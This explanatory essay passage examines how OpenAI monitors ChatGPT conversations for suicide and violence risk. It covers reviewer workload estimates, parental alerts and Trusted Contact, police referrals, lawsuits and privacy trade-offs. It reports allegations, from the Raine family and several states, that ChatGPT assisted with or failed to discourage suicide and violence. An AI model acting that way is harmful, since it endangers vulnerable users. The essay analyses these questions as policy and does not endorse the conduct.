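OpenAI has to find such cases among a very large number of users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

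The Australian Psychological Society calculated that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, so the same share would be more than 1.35 million people.

Suppose a person reviewed each of those users' conversations once a week. With $U$ users, a share $s$ who need review, $t$ minutes per review and $h$ hours of reviewing per employee per week, the number of reviewers needed is

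$$R = \frac{U s t}{60h}.$$

Reviewing 1.35 million users in a week would require 3,750 reviewers, assuming each review takes five minutes and each reviewer works 30 hours. Five minutes is a short time to read weeks of conversation and decide whether to call a parent. The estimate also assumes that the classifier flags only these users. If it also flagged 1% of the other users, the number of reviewers would rise to about 29,000, because users who aren't at risk greatly outnumber those who are.

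Most of the 1.35 million people are probably not in immediate danger, so a company doesn't need to review all their cases, but it does need a way to choose among them. A hundred reviewers working at the same speed could handle 36,000 cases a week, or fewer than 3% of the total. An automated ranking would determine which cases they see, and if it were based on each user's most alarming message, it could leave out someone whose flags had been rising for months.

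Referrals to the police are much rarer still. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 that quarter and gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of the year. That is about 21,000 a month, against about 70 police referrals. One likely reason for the gap is that an image of child abuse is illegal whoever sends it, and a program can match known images by their hashes. To judge whether a violent sentence is a threat, a person has to examine its context.

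### New alerts and referral rules

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and OpenAI may notify the parent if its systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations.

OpenAI added a similar option for adults in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can name an adult, who has to accept the role. If the system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then check the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. The notification says that self-harm came up in a worrying way but doesn't include a transcript.

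A parental alert could have provided the action outside the chat that was missing in Adam Raine's case, but only if his parents had linked their account and a reviewer had examined the flags. Neither parental alerts nor the trusted contact feature can help someone who has no linked parent or trusted contact, and people who hide their distress from everyone may be especially unlikely to name a contact.

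OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for cases involving violence against others. Trained staff examine each flagged account or conversation together with the user's earlier behaviour. They send the most serious cases for deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. The company has also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

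In October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT is to share less information that could be misused. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to all users it believes are under 18. It also plans to end some conversations in which a person seems fixated on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

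Ending a conversation stops ChatGPT from making things worse, but it may also leave a distressed person alone. In their complaint, the Raines criticise a May 2024 instruction that ChatGPT never "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. A better rule might be to stop discussing anything dangerous while continuing to offer help, but that again depends on the model behaving reliably late in a long conversation.

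### Lawsuits by state and provincial governments

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states say that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. These allegations concern what OpenAI promised and how it designed the product more than whether it should have reported a particular user.

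British Columbia's suit of 21 September covers reporting. The province wants OpenAI to pay costs arising from the shooting and asks the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI disputes that it has a general duty of this kind. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the conversations and discussed calling the police. But if liability depends on what a company has read, companies have a reason to review fewer conversations. A law requiring a minimum level of monitoring would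 remove that incentive but reduce privacy further.

### The case against wider reporting

OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because people tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else. Human review already means that a stranger may read such a conversation. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, raised this concern in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, but she also doubts that AI can recognise distress well enough by itself.

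A false alarm can bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing fiction or needed a doctor. Futurism points out that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to get the police to raid that person's home. To detect this, reviewers would need evidence about the account, such as where and when its owner normally logs in.

Therapists have faced a similar conflict since the 1970s, when California's *Tarasoff* rulings established that they may have to protect someone a patient threatens. APPSO sees the same problem with chatbots: users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, which hides the people most in need of help. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be the share of at-risk users who stop confiding because of the reporting policy, and $c$ the average loss to each. Let $r$ be the share of the remaining users for whom the company raises an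 alert, and $g$ the average benefit of an alert. Leaving false alarms aside, the policy does more good than harm if

$$(1-a)\,r\,g > a\,c.$$

If 10% of at-risk users stop confiding and reviewers can raise alerts for 3% of the rest, each alert has to do nearly four times as much good as each lost conversation does harm for the benefits to outweigh the harm. Alerts may well do that much good if they go to people in immediate danger. The harm from each lost conversation, $c$, could also be small, or even negative, if long conversations with a chatbot make some people worse, as the Raines allege.

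Supporters of reporting can reply that people still see therapists even though confidentiality has limits. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasts ChatGPT with a human therapist, who would have had to report that a patient was a danger to herself. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask more questions before deciding whether to report, whereas a reviewer may have only a few minutes with a transcript. Alerting a friend the user has chosen intrudes much less than calling the police, so a company can reasonably require less evidence for it.

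Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them. According to APPSO, US law lets a company disclose messages in an emergency but sets no standard for when it should. Other companies make such referrals too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. A legal standard would make these decisions more consistent, but if it punished only missed threats, companies would protect themselves by reporting many harmless people.

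### Evidence that the changes help

OpenAI's published results mostly concern ChatGPT's replies. In difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from an October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimates that its newer models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, where it had admitted a weakness. The replies improved, but these results don't measure how many people felt better, sought help or survived. What counts as a good reply is also uncertain, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

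To support Trusted Contact, OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. This makes it plausible that the feature helps, but an alert from a company differs from an existing friendship, and the announcement includes no outcome data. Comparing users who have a trusted contact with those who don't would be misleading, because people who can name one may already have more support. A fairer test would compare similar users before and after the feature reached their country, though serious outcomes are rare and OpenAI often wouldn't learn about them.

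OpenAI plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. A count of referrals will show how often it contacts the police, but judging whether the referrals help would also require knowing how many the police found credible, how long each took, and how many led them to someone in danger. The company could also ask families who receive alerts whether they contacted the person concerned and whether the warning was justified.
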